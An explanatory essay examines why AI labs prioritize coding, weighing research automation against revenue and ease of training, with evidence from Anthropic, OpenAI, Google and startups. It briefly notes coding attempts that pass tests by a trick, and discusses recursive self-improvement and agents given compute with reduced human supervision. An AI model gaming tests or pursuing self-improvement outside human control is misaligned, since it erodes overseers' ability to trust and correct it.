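# Automating AI research as a reason labs prioritize coding and machine-learning engineering

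## The work of AI research and the reasons a lab might automate it

Automating AI research means having AI systems do the work of building better AI systems. The companies that train the most capable models (the "frontier labs", chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) state this as an aim. Their models also became good at writing and running code, a large part of that work, earlier than at most other professional skills. The labs may have made their models good at coding because they wanted help with research, but two other explanations also fit: software tools sell, and code is unusually easy to train a model on. How much weight the research explanation deserves depends partly on what AI researchers do all day.

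### What AI researchers do

AI research and development (AI R&D) combines science and engineering. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop that included staff of frontier labs, divides the work between the two main research jobs at those labs. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas get computing time. Research engineers write the code for experiments, keep them from crashing, look for bugs, make programs run faster and assemble data. The jobs overlap a good deal. One of the eight researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) remarked that people in AI who do no engineering are almost always managing people who do.

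Economists who study automation would normally turn to O\*NET, a US database that describes about 1,000 occupations by their tasks, for a finer breakdown. Its entry for computer research scientists is too vague to help, listing tasks as broad as solving problems that involve hardware and software. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, offers a replacement with more than sixty tasks under six phases. The descriptions in the table below follow the short version in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which uses the same scheme to sort how the company's own researchers use AI. The example tasks draw on Epoch AI's list and Owen's interviews.

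| Phase | What it covers | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Choosing whether to scale up a training recipe that worked in a small trial |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Planning an experiment whose two possible outcomes would tell two hypotheses apart |
| Build | Code and datasets | Writing the code for a change to a model's architecture |
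| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users | Watching a training run and restoring it when a machine fails |
| Analyze | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work | Reading a model's wrong answers and finding that most of them share one cause |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Writing a memo with the main results for another team |

Epoch AI also scores every task from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. At 2, the AI speeds up parts of the task while a person directs and reviews everything. At 4, it completes most of the task from a general request, and the person supervises and approves. At 5, it needs little or no human involvement. Epoch AI's staff set the scores by judgment and admit that they are subjective. The list is more useful for seeing which parts of the job a model's improvement on a coding test affects (mostly "build")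 and which it doesn't.

No list of AI research tasks is complete. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* warns that a big research project contains "dark matter", work that fits none of the categories. Epoch AI adds that future AI systems might make progress in ways quite unlike human research, which a list of human tasks would miss.

### From an idea to a trained model

Sparse attention, one such improvement, shows how the phases connect. A language model processes text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the standard design, a mechanism called attention compares each token with every token before it, so a text of *n* tokens takes roughly *n*²/2 comparisons. For 100,000 tokens that is 5 billion comparisons, which the model repeats across its many layers. A researcher might suspect that most of them contribute nothing. Comparing each token with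 only 2,000 others would take 200 million comparisons, a twenty-fifth of the original number, and the lab could train on much longer documents for the same money.

Someone first has to decide that this idea deserves weeks of work ahead of the others on the list. The next step is design, which includes deciding whether the model should keep the nearest 2,000 tokens or 2,000 picked out by a small learned filter. It also includes deciding what would count as success, perhaps half the compute with no measurable loss of accuracy.

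After that, the work is mostly coding. An engineer replaces the attention mechanism in an existing program, rewrites it to run fast on the lab's chips, and finds out why the first version fails. One of Owen's interviewees had spent at least a month implementing variants of sparse attention. Another guessed that debugging takes about 70 percent of coding time, if everything after the first failure counts as debugging.

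The team then trains one small model with the old mechanism and one with the new, and compares them on the same tests. The result is often ambiguous, because a drop in accuracy may mean that the idea is bad or that the code contains a mistake that triggers no error message. Finding out which takes more code and more experiments. If the small trial succeeds, the team repeats it at larger sizes, because small models don't reliably show how a method will behave in a large one. The change goes into a core training run only after these larger trials, alongside other teams' changes and with staff watching for faults. OpenAI describes much of AI research as the work of getting an improvement into one of its core models, and notes that a failure at any step can hold up the whole loop.

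Six of the eight people Owen interviewed stressed that planning and choosing hypotheses are very important, though these seem to take little dedicated time. All eight described engineering and debugging as important and time-consuming. They disagreed about how much time they would save with an AI that could carry out well-defined experiments, such as swapping in sparse attention. One researcher said 60 percent of working time. Another said "hours or days in a multi-month project", and objected that writing the code oneself is part of the research, because it forces the researcher to notice every decision and remember it when something later breaks. Eight interviews from 2024 cannot establish the true share. But the objection matters, because the case for automating engineering depends on how much progress it adds, which is different from how many hours it saves.

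### Coding agents and how labs train them

Labs now use coding agents for this work. These are AI systems that write, run and correct code over many steps with little human input. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how they developed inside the company. From 2023 to 2025, staff pasted short snippets from chatbots into their own files. Later agents could edit whole files, and today's agents also run the code and delegate hours of work to other agents. Running the code is the important step because an agent that receives the error message can try again without waiting for a person.

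Labs train such agents partly by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and receives a score, and training then adjusts the model slightly to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The score, or reward, is verifiable when a program can compute it. Suppose a model makes 64 attempts at fixing a bug, and the software's tests give each attempt 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. If eight pass, the average score is 0.125, so each success is 0.875 above the average and each failure is 0.125 below it. A simple version of the method makes the steps of the successful attempts more likely and the steps of the failures less likely, in proportion to those differences.

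Nobody has to read any of the 64 attempts, and the lab can repeat the procedure on many thousands of problems. The lab needs problems of suitable difficulty, because if every attempt passes or every attempt fails, all the distances are zero and the model learns nothing. It also needs good tests, because an attempt that passes by a trick earns the same score of 1 as a real repair.

Research taste, the skill of choosing what is worth pursuing, is much harder to train in this way. Anthropic includes in it choosing important problems, sensing which findings are reliable, and recognizing when to drop a line of work. No program can check such choices in a minute. Researchers learn only much later, if at all, whether sparse attention was worth the month of work, because nobody repeats the month with a different idea.

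An AI system with both engineering skill and research taste could do all the work of AI research. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems designing and building their own successors. Anthropic reserves the term for a system that does this fully autonomously. OpenAI writes about "full" recursive self-improvement and progress toward it, which allows for partial forms in which people still set the direction.

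### The research-automation motive

A lab has a research-automation motive for improving a skill when it wants the skill because it speeds up the lab's own research, whatever customers would pay for it. The reasoning goes step by step:

1. The lab trains a model to be better at, say, implementing and debugging experiments.
2. Its researchers use the model and get through more experiments in a month.
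3. More improvements reach the next model, or the same improvements reach it sooner.
4. The next model is better at implementing and debugging too, so the following round starts from a higher level.

The lab gets this gain by using the model itself, so it would benefit even if it never sold the model. By contrast, a model that drafts contracts well is worth little to the lab unless law firms subscribe.

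Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, describe the same loop, in which AI systems produce software improvements that yield more capable systems, which produce further improvements. They caution that the empirical evidence for it is limited. At least one example of a single pass through the loop comes from the workshop that Toner and colleagues report on. An employee of a frontier lab described using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand reinforcement learning environments, in which a model attempts tasks and receives scores. The environments were for training future models, and he could not have made nearly so many by himself.

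A lab's motive to automate a skill depends on how much of the research the skill covers. If the skill takes up a share *s* of the work, and AI makes that share *k* times faster, the whole goes faster by a factor of 1/((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*). Using the estimate of the interviewee who put the share at 60 percent, an agent that did that part five times faster would speed up the whole by a factor of 1/(0.4 + 0.12), or about 1.9. Even an infinitely fast agent would bring the factor only to 2.5, because the other 40 percent would take as long as before. A lab that reasons this way should want engineering skill first, since it fills so many hours, and then turn to whatever remains slow, which eventually includes taste.

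The calculation assumes that researchers' time is the scarce input, which may be wrong. Experiments run on expensive chips, and a lab that already keeps all its chips busy gains less from writing experiments faster. Three of Owen's interviewees made a similar point, that agents also need computing power, which a lab might prefer to use for experiments. OpenAI also lists computing power among the limits on its progress. Labs would still have a reason to automate research, though a weaker one, because better code reduces the computing power each experiment needs and better judgment means fewer wasted experiments.

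### Three rival explanations

Revenue is the most obvious alternative explanation for the labs' focus on coding. Companies spend heavily on software development and will pay for tools that make their engineers faster. Fast Company's *Why AI labs are betting big on AI coding* describes the labs as spending far more than they earn, so they need the money.

Models are also good at coding because it is easier for them to learn. Code either works or fails, so current training methods improve coding more readily than skills without a clear right answer. If a lab wanted its models to be equally good at everything, they would still become good at coding first.

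Another explanation is the developers' own expertise. Toner and colleagues point out that the people who build the models know the models' strengths and weaknesses and are most familiar with AI R&D tasks, so they end up putting effort into making models good at those tasks, even if nobody planned it. This explanation is the hardest to distinguish from the research-automation motive because both predict skill at AI research in particular. They differ over whether the labs intended it.

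These reasons are compatible. A lab can sell a coding agent and also use it to develop its next model, and low training costs help with both. Fast Company describes coding tools as bringing in money now while advancing a longer bet on self-improving AI. It also suggests that revenue "may not be the labs' main motivation", but that is a journalist's reading of the companies and is weak evidence. It is unclear how much each reason contributed, and whether the labs would have put as much into coding if it had been useless for research. Success at coding doesn't settle this, since every explanation predicts it. Tasks for which the explanations make different predictions are more informative, such as monitoring large training runs, which takes up researchers' time but has few outside buyers.

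### From Good to the automated alignment researcher

The idea predates the labs. In 1951 Alan Turing thought it probable that thinking machines, once started, would converse with each other to sharpen their wits. The statistician I. J. Good made the classic version of the argument in a 1965 paper. He imagined a machine that surpasses every human in all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good's argument starts from a machine that already outdoes people at everything, but the motive for automating research requires only one that helps with part of the job. Machines that could do this arrived gradually. In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google used reinforcement learning to search for neural network designs; in 2021 GitHub released Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer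 types; and in 2022 Anthropic published a method for training a model on feedback from another model. In July 2023 OpenAI started a program to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher (alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people intend) and pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. It gave safety as the reason, saying that people would need help from AI to supervise systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI disbanded the team within a year, but it now aims to build an automated researcher for AI in general, with alignment as one part of the work.

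## What the labs say they are aiming for

Labs often say that they want AI systems to do AI research, but they much less often say that they trained their models to code for that reason. Only the second kind of statement would be direct evidence that labs prioritize coding in order to automate research, so readers usually have to infer how the stated aim affected training.

The consequences of being wrong also differ widely between speakers. A company that misleads investors can end up in court. Missing a public deadline is embarrassing, while an executive who exaggerates on a podcast usually faces no consequences. Reporters risk their reputations when they write about a lab, and they may know what its staff say in private.

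### Anthropic's prospectus

Among the labs, Anthropic has said the most about its aims where false statements carry the greatest legal risk. In October 2026 it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company submits before it first sells shares to the public. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue the company over an important falsehood or a misleading omission in the statement, without having to prove intent to deceive. Some parts of the filing are still more reliable than others. Outsiders can check revenue, but they can hardly prove a plan false. Listing many risks protects the company, because it has more to fear from omitting a danger than from exaggerating one.

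In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarizes the core business plan in Anthropic's filing as "closing the loop", which he equates with recursive self-improvement. He says Anthropic also claims that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. This is his own summary, and it is blunter than a company's lawyers usually allow. Anthropic also uses the phrase in *When AI builds itself*, as its name for the stage after today's autonomous agents. It dates that stage "20XX?" and describes agents that could build and train models themselves, so that Claude would keep improving later versions of Claude.

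The claim about rivals makes the research-automation motive hard to separate from revenue. If two labs start with equally good models and one automates much of its research, that lab's models will improve faster, customers will switch to them, and the slower lab will lose the income that pays for its chips. A lab that reasons this way wants automated research for the sake of future sales, but it still has the research-automation motive because it values coding skill for improving its own research. So the ample evidence that Anthropic thinks commercially doesn't by itself count against the motive. The plan as Mowshowitz describes it is only an aim, though, and doesn't explain why Claude learned to code before it learned other things.

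Anthropic also warns investors that automated research is a danger, and it revised this warning twice in about two weeks. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the versions. On October 26, Anthropic warned that its development might speed up significantly without the company noticing until afterwards. On November 2, it added that it had already missed such an acceleration in the past. In the same amendment, it said that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its own safety policy for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" (Zinner, 2026, *Better Models, Better Tools, or a Positive Feedback Loop?*). On November 10, it said that it had met the threshold. It based this judgment on its overall pace and the models it expects to build, not on what current models had shown.

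The threshold comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safety measures the company plans to take as its models become more capable. Anthropic can meet it with a single model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it doesn't think it is close to having. It can also meet the threshold if its models improve as much in one year as they otherwise would in two. Anthropic compares the pace with both what it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. It must also be plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must look likely to bring even greater acceleration. Zinner notes that Anthropic distinguishes this from a doubling of researchers' productivity, which need not make the models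 improve twice as fast.

The November 10 statement is partly a forecast, because the policy lets Anthropic count acceleration that it expects. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (the technical report on how Anthropic tested that model), dated November 9, the company wrote that the model did not meet the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the system card concerns one model, while the filing concerns where the company thinks its research is heading.

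The threshold does not establish Anthropic's motive, because it measures how fast the company's models improve, and Anthropic could reach that speed with coding agents it built for customers and then also used internally. The statement does show that Anthropic expects automated research to work and is confident enough to tell investors so. That expectation gives the company a reason to train for the skills involved, whether or not it acted on that reason.

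*Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A* (Hunt, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it doesn't expect to be able to safely let Claude design and build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision or understanding, even if this becomes technically possible. The company is considering policy changes that would keep people in control of the work. Taken at face value, this means Anthropic wants AI systems to carry out most of the research while people direct it, rather than full automation. For this plan, the models need to be excellent at research engineering, but modest research taste could be enough, at least for a while.

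Lawyers would want a warning like this in the prospectus in case the danger turned out to be real. The people selling the shares would have no reason to object, because an investor can read a warning about runaway progress as a promise that it will happen. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), noted that skeptics would point out that a prospectus both discloses and promotes. It still thought the warning deserved to be taken seriously, because Claude had improved so much during 2026, especially at coding, mathematics and cybersecurity. That improvement is a fair reason to believe Anthropic about the speed of progress, but it doesn't show what the company was aiming for when it trained the models.

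Anthropic also makes a commercial case for the same skills in the same document. It reported revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, says the company wants to give customers millions of autonomous collaborators that handle assignments lasting weeks. An agent that can work on a client's software for that long could also work on the code for a training run.

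The business writer Byrne Hobart argues in *Understanding Anthropic* (2026) that programmers were a good first market for the company. Programmers at the companies keenest on AI adopt new tools before anyone else, and some spend heavily on them. A business user at the 95th percentile of spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, spends about 20 times as much per month as a business user who doesn't have it. Some of the software these customers write also uses AI models, so Anthropic can earn money both when they write it and when it runs. Hobart considers Anthropic's own engineers the most important early users. If he is right, the company's customers and its researchers wanted nearly the same product, and Anthropic seldom had to choose between them.

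### OpenAI's dated targets

On a livestream in October 2025, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company expected to have AI systems that could do research at the level of an intern by September 2026, and systems capable of more advanced research by March 2028. These targets are public, though not legally binding. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that OpenAI announced a corporate restructuring and a revised agreement with Microsoft on the same day, so its investors had particular reason to pay attention.

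In September 2026 OpenAI said it had reached its intern target. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI judged this by its own metrics and defined the research intern as "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction". A good coding agent comes close to meeting that definition. For example, replacing an attention mechanism according to a clear specification, training two small models and reporting the difference between them would count as a well-defined research task.

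The target for 2028 is much more demanding. Kahn describes the automated AI researcher as a system that would choose its own research questions and need less human help to run experiments. It would also have to do the deciding and designing, where research taste matters most. In its September statement, OpenAI said people still choose the research priorities, assess ideas and results, and have the final word on scaling up, pausing or releasing a system. It also said it was making strong progress toward the 2028 target, but it can make a lot of progress in engineering without getting much closer to automating those decisions.

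The order of OpenAI's two target dates fits two explanations equally well. The lab may be starting with engineering because it takes up so many of its researchers' hours, or it may be starting with the tasks that are easiest to train a model on, since a well-defined task usually comes with a clear test of success.

The link to training priorities comes from the press. The Information wrote that the goal of an automated researcher was one reason OpenAI had focused so heavily on its models' coding abilities, because these could help automate researchers' tasks, such as solving math problems and running experiments. The statement supports the research-automation motive, and it appeared less than a day after the livestream, from a reporter who covers the company closely. However, the reporter, Stephanie Palazzolo, refers to her outlet's earlier coverage for the point and names no source. "One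 reason" could also mean the main reason or a minor one. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to focus on coding, since it sells coding tools, and the article doesn't show how much the research goal added to that.

### Meta and the coding startups

Meta makes its money from advertising, so it is a useful case for separating the research motive for building coding agents from the sales motive. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2025 that Meta was working on a coding agent and an AI research agent to advance its research on Llama, its family of language models. He said Meta was building these agents mainly for its own use and wasn't trying to make a general tool for developers.

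Zuckerberg thus stated the link outright, and he also ruled out the most obvious commercial explanation, that Meta planned to sell the agents. He risked little, because a remark about internal tools is unlikely to prompt a lawsuit, and the remark would have appealed to researchers Meta wanted to hire. But it is hard to see why he would have made up the part about not selling the agents, since investors generally prefer to hear about products.

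Zuckerberg's account shows that a large lab can want coding agents for research with no plan to sell them. But Meta's models didn't lead the field in coding. The models that became exceptionally good at it came from Anthropic and OpenAI, which both had programmers as paying customers. Meta had the research motive too, and it was perhaps stronger there relative to sales, so money, data and skill at training must also have mattered.

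Magic, a San Francisco startup that trains models for programming, has described automating research and code generation as the most promising path to safe general AI, because such systems could improve models and work on alignment more reliably than people could alone. Magic therefore saw code generation as a route to automated research from early on, and its product for programmers as a step toward that goal.

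Reflection AI, which two former Google DeepMind researchers founded, also began with autonomous coding but gave a different reason. The founders expected the abilities a fully autonomous programmer needs, such as advanced reasoning and learning from its own attempts, to carry over to other work on a computer. A lab that believed this would put coding first even if it did not intend to use the agents for AI research, and even if the agents sold badly. This argument is closest to the one about ease of learning, since code gives a model easy practice and quick feedback. But it also makes coding a strategic starting point, because the lab hopes the skill will transfer.

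Magic and Reflection AI both had to persuade investors that a coding product could lead to something much larger, so their statements warrant some skepticism. But a founding argument is harder to tailor to the results than a later explanation, because the founders make it before they know what their models will be good at.

### Forecasts and aims

Outside the prospectus, Anthropic tends to describe self-improving AI more as something that may be coming than as something it has chosen to build. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic writes that it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems, which speeds up its work, and that this trend, taken far enough, "points to" a system that could design its own successor. It says such a system isn't inevitable but might arrive sooner than most institutions are ready for.

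Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who heads its research and policy arm, the Anthropic Institute, gave a probability of more than 60 percent in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028. He described a system that people could tell to "make a better version of yourself" and that would do so without help. In its research agenda, the Institute promises to publish detailed information about how AI tools have sped up Anthropic's work, and asks how to run a "fire drill" for an intelligence explosion with lab leaders, boards and governments.

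Clark's forecast fits more than one attitude inside Anthropic. The company could be training Claude toward this result as fast as it can, or it could expect a rival to get there whatever it does. The forecast is also partly about Anthropic's own behavior. A lab that expects its models to build their successors also decides every month which skills to train, so it has some influence over whether the forecast comes true.

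Booth (2026) wrote in *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* that companies including Anthropic and OpenAI were racing to automate AI research, and Kahn described OpenAI as pursuing recursive self-improvement "like many AI companies". OpenAI has been more guarded in its official statements. In a December 2025 post mentioned in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), it called recursive self-improvement potentially dangerous if researchers don't share information about it.

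A lab may also feel that it has little choice. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic supported a pause in AI development, provided that several well-resourced labs near the frontier, in several countries, agreed to stop on the same terms. This fits the fear of losing to rivals that Mowshowitz found in the prospectus. A lab in that position might prefer that nobody automate AI research but still train its own models to do it, because it expects to fall behind and have no influence otherwise.

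### The safety rationale

Besides speed and market share, the most important reason the labs give for automating research is safety. OpenAI gave it as the reason for its 2023 alignment program, and Pachocki made a broader version of the argument in *An Alien Mind*, an essay OpenAI published alongside its September 2026 statement. Kahn reports that Pachocki sees "the need to build defensive systems" as the best argument for moving quickly to much smarter models. Capable AI already finds ways into computer systems that people can't find. Pachocki expects the risks to grow and thinks defenders will need models at least as good as the ones they are defending against.

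Kahn objects that this argument is circular because its answer to the danger of powerful AI is more powerful AI. The objection is strongest if the labs are the main source of the danger, since they would have less to defend against if every frontier lab slowed down together. It is weaker if other developers are likely to build dangerous systems anyway, because a careful lab that stops would then give up its defenses without removing the threat.

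Pachocki seems to accept part of the objection. In the same essay, he hopes for voluntary slowdowns and writes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He could consistently hold that labs should build defensive systems only as fast as their confidence in safety allows, but that position gives much less support to a deadline. OpenAI has a date for the automated researcher, yet admits that it doesn't "yet know how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI". For Pachocki, the hard part of automating AI research is keeping people involved as the systems improve.

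A lab that wanted to automate safety research would train its models to code for almost the same reasons as a lab that wanted faster progress. Alignment researchers also write code, run experiments and interpret ambiguous results, so even a lab that cared only about automating safety research would train its models in research engineering. The difference would show up in how the lab used the agents, for example in the share of their computing time that went to safety work. Even this evidence would be ambiguous. Pachocki expects progress in AI to depend increasingly on whether labs can trust their monitoring, and if he is right, a lab that wants faster progress must also automate some safety research.

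Anthropic's legal form gives its version of the rationale slightly more substance. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and Delaware law requires it to balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose, the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company also told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz thinks the S-1 filing as a whole plays down this danger, mentioning existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. The stated purpose is broad enough to cover either racing toward automated research, if the directors believe a careful lab should get there first, or refusing to do so.

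Clark offered a more hopeful reason when he told Axios that Anthropic and other companies would try to steer self-improving AI toward biology, medicine and robotics, including problems such as cancer on which progress is very hard. That goal would justify wanting AI that is good at science in general, but it would justify starting with AI research only if better AI is the quickest way to better medicine. Good's old argument about intelligent machines gives some reason to think so, but Clark's remarks to Axios don't establish it.

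### Reasons to discount the statements

What labs say about self-improvement also reaches potential recruits and investors. A bold target helps a lab attract researchers who want to work on the problem and could choose another employer. Investors are deciding whether to pay for years of computing power, and an approaching breakthrough is a good reason to pay now. Fortune noted that three of the main labs were approaching stock market listings when Anthropic published its June essay. Axios called the Anthropic Institute's agenda partly "a positioning play" by a company whose brand is responsibility. Some of the skeptics in Stokel-Walker (2026), *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, see such announcements as business strategy, and the computer scientist Mark Riedl spoke of a "hype train".

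OpenAI announced its aim of building an automated alignment researcher in July 2023, and Anthropic released Claude Code, as a research preview, only in February 2025. At least one lab therefore wanted automated research well before coding agents became a large business. This is evidence against a purely commercial explanation, in which a lab found that its models were good at coding, noticed how much programmers would pay, and only then began to describe coding as the way to automate research. But an aim announced in 2023 doesn't show that anyone chose training tasks to serve it in the following years, and a lab can sincerely hold an aim for a long time before it affects the budget.

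Some of the statements are awkward for the labs that made them, which makes them easier to believe. Anthropic gained little by admitting that it had failed to notice its own acceleration, as did OpenAI by admitting that it doesn't know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. A skeptic could still call these admissions advertising, since they make the technology sound powerful. But they concern danger and speed, so they don't show why the labs prioritize coding. An honest lab could make all of them and still have trained its models to code because programmers pay well.

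The explicit claims about why a lab built coding skill come from weaker sources: a podcast, startups' pitches and one sentence in The Information. Sergey Brin's memos to Google staff are better evidence because he wrote them for people who had to act on them. But even a sincere executive probably couldn't say how much less the lab would have trained its models to code if coding had been useless for research. Nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic has had to decide that, because the same agents served both researchers and customers from the start.

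## Where labs put their staff, compute and tests

Every frontier lab is short of chips and experienced researchers, so a lab that gives more of them to coding has fewer left for other work. Decisions about staff and chips are therefore better evidence of a lab's priorities than public statements, since executives can praise every goal at once. Coding agents serve both customers and researchers, so the decisions that best show why a lab prioritizes coding are those it would be unlikely to make for sales alone, or for research alone.

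### Google's late turn to coding

In February 2025 Google co-founder Sergey Brin sent a memo to the team behind Gemini, the company's main family of AI models. Li (2025), in *Sergey Brin says ‘final race to A.G.I. is afoot’*, describes the memo based on reporting by The New York Times. Brin wanted the team to use Google's own AI to become the "most efficient coders and A.I. scientists in the world". He expected self-improving AI to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level cognitive abilities. This is close to a full statement of the research-automation motive. Coding agents were barely a business at the time, since Anthropic released its preview of Claude Code that same month. But the instructions Li reports are about working habits, telling staff to use more AI for coding, come to the office at least every weekday and work about 60 hours a week.

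Google's training priorities apparently didn't change to match. In Nolan (2026), *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, an engineer at Google DeepMind says the company failed to prioritize Gemini's coding in the summer of 2025 because it was busy protecting its search traffic and trying to beat OpenAI at chat. Two people gave Reuters a different explanation, in an article CTech published as *Sergey Brin is pushing Google to go all in on Gemini*. They said coding received fewer resources because computing capacity was limited and Gemini's many project leaders disagreed. Brin held no executive position and may have lacked the power to overrule them.

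In April 2026, after Anthropic had pulled ahead with a preview of Claude Mythos, Google DeepMind formed a special team for coding, and Brin urged hundreds of employees at a town hall to move faster. The Decoder's *Google builds elite team to close the coding gap with Anthropic* identifies the team's leader as Sebastian Borgeaud, who previously ran pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Choosing someone with that experience suggests that the lab considers the work a priority. The team works on long programming tasks, such as writing new software from scratch, for which a model has to read through files and work out what the user wants.

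In an internal memo, Brin wrote that Google had to "urgently bridge the gap in agentic execution" to win "the final sprint", and that its models should become the "primary developers" of code. He also told employees that better coding was a step toward AI that can improve itself. A strong coding agent, combined with AI that handles math problems and experiments, could eventually do much of the work of AI researchers and engineers.

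The timing suggests that competition triggered the change. Brin had wanted AI to speed up Google's research for more than a year, but the change came only after Anthropic took the lead. Google also had reason to fear falling behind in research speed, however, so both product competition and research automation could explain the coding team.

Google also put more emphasis on models trained on its private code, which is very different from the public code that coding agents usually learn from. It can't release these models, but McNamee writes in *Google launches strike team to improve AI coding models* that they can help improve models it does release. (McNamee and The Decoder both rely on reporting by The Information, so they don't confirm each other.) This decision fits internal use better than product competition, because a company that cared only about selling coding agents would have less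 reason to train a model it can't sell. But internal use includes much more than AI research. In February, Google's finance chief said that coding agents were writing around half of the company's code. Google's engineers also maintain its search engine and advertising systems, and making them all faster would be very valuable even if none of them worked on Gemini.

Brin required every Gemini engineer to use internal agents for complex, multi-step tasks. That order fits a goal of automating research, because these engineers do AI R&D. Google also ranks its teams by how much they use Jetski, its internal coding tool, and some teams outside DeepMind make engineers attend AI training sessions. These two policies look more like an ordinary attempt to make software staff work faster.

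Google soon widened the coding team's task. People familiar with the change told The Information that the team would also train Gemini for other work, such as creating presentations, so that Google could catch up with Anthropic in the most lucrative uses of AI. Creating presentations is a tiny part of AI research, so this decision fits product competition better than an effort to automate research.

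Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that Google's next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, had missed its release dates because the company hadn't prioritized coding. According to Reuters' sources, Google held the model back for two months after internal tests showed it behind rivals in areas including coding. Google thus treated weak coding as a reason to delay a release. A spokesperson conceded to Nolan that the company needed to improve at coding and agents.

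Brin himself stayed focused on research automation. In June 2026 he said he was "deep into self-improvement game", as Search Engine Journal quotes him. In August a source told Reuters that Brin had used his influence as co-founder to push resources toward particular areas, including recursive self-improvement. That would mean Google was giving resources specifically to research automation, but the claim comes from one anonymous person and includes no amounts, and Google declined to answer questions about Brin's involvement. The same month, Google put DeepMind under Koray Kavukcuoglu, an executive known inside the company for caring about commercialization. Some teams that had been free to pursue research unconnected with Gemini didn't know whether they would survive. Google could have made this change to improve its products or to speed up AI research.

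By autumn, DeepMind had staff working on recursive self-improvement for Gemini. 凤凰网's *布林称谷歌Gemini 4模型开始自助研发* (2026), which relays a Business Insider article, identifies Vihan Jain as the head of this work. Jain said people used to request raw chips for post-training, the later stage in which a lab shapes a model's behavior and skills, but had begun to request an allowance to use Argon, a Gemini 4 model, instead.

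In November Kavukcuoglu said on DeepMind's podcast that AI agents now control part of the lab's computing budget. *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the agents choose and run experiments for the next Gemini model. Google's cloud business, its main source of AI revenue, competes with DeepMind for the same limited supply of chips, so the company gives up possible income when it lets agents experiment on them. This decision fits the goal of automating research, and is hard to explain by product competition unless Google expects that the experiments might produce better models. DeepMind hasn't disclosed how large the agents' share is, and it could be small. Kavukcuoglu has also credited recursive self-improvement with Google's recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement* (Faridi,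 2026). But all this happened after AI had become good at coding, so it can't explain why coding came early.

Labs put some of their money and staff for self-improvement outside their coding teams. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that Google is backing Discovery Loop and giving it computing power. The startup plans to use its automated research system first on its own AI architectures. Axios also reports that Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines Lab, which she co-founded, to lead work on recursive self-improvement at OpenAI. Her hiring is consistent with an effort to automate research, but it isn't enough to tell how many people or chips OpenAI assigned to the work. Google's support for Discovery Loop could also be an ordinary investment.

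Jasjeet Sekhon, DeepMind's chief strategy officer, makes the broadest claim about spending. In The Information's *Google DeepMind Exec Says Unprecedented Capex Is Actually a Bet On ‘RSI’*, he explains the huge sums going into AI infrastructure as a bet on recursive self-improvement. He may be right about what the spenders hope for. But a data center can serve paying customers as well as run experiments, and its owner can change the mix later, so the construction budget alone isn't evidence for one motive over the other.

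### OpenAI's decision to close Sora

OpenAI's clearest sacrifice was Sora, its video generator. The Sora app, released in September 2025, reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had. On March 24, 2026, OpenAI said it would close the app, the website and the service that let other companies' software use the model. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) now carries a notice that the product has been unavailable since April 26.

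OpenAI's public explanation for closing Sora was that it was looking to narrow its focus and its human and computer resources, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). A spokesperson quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI shutting down Sora video generator* mentioned growing demand for compute and said that Sora's researchers would continue to work on world simulation for robotics, which involves models that learn how objects behave and interact in physical space. The spokesperson didn't give automated AI research as a reason, and OpenAI didn't say that it was moving Sora's researchers to coding, so the closure probably freed more chips than staff for other projects.

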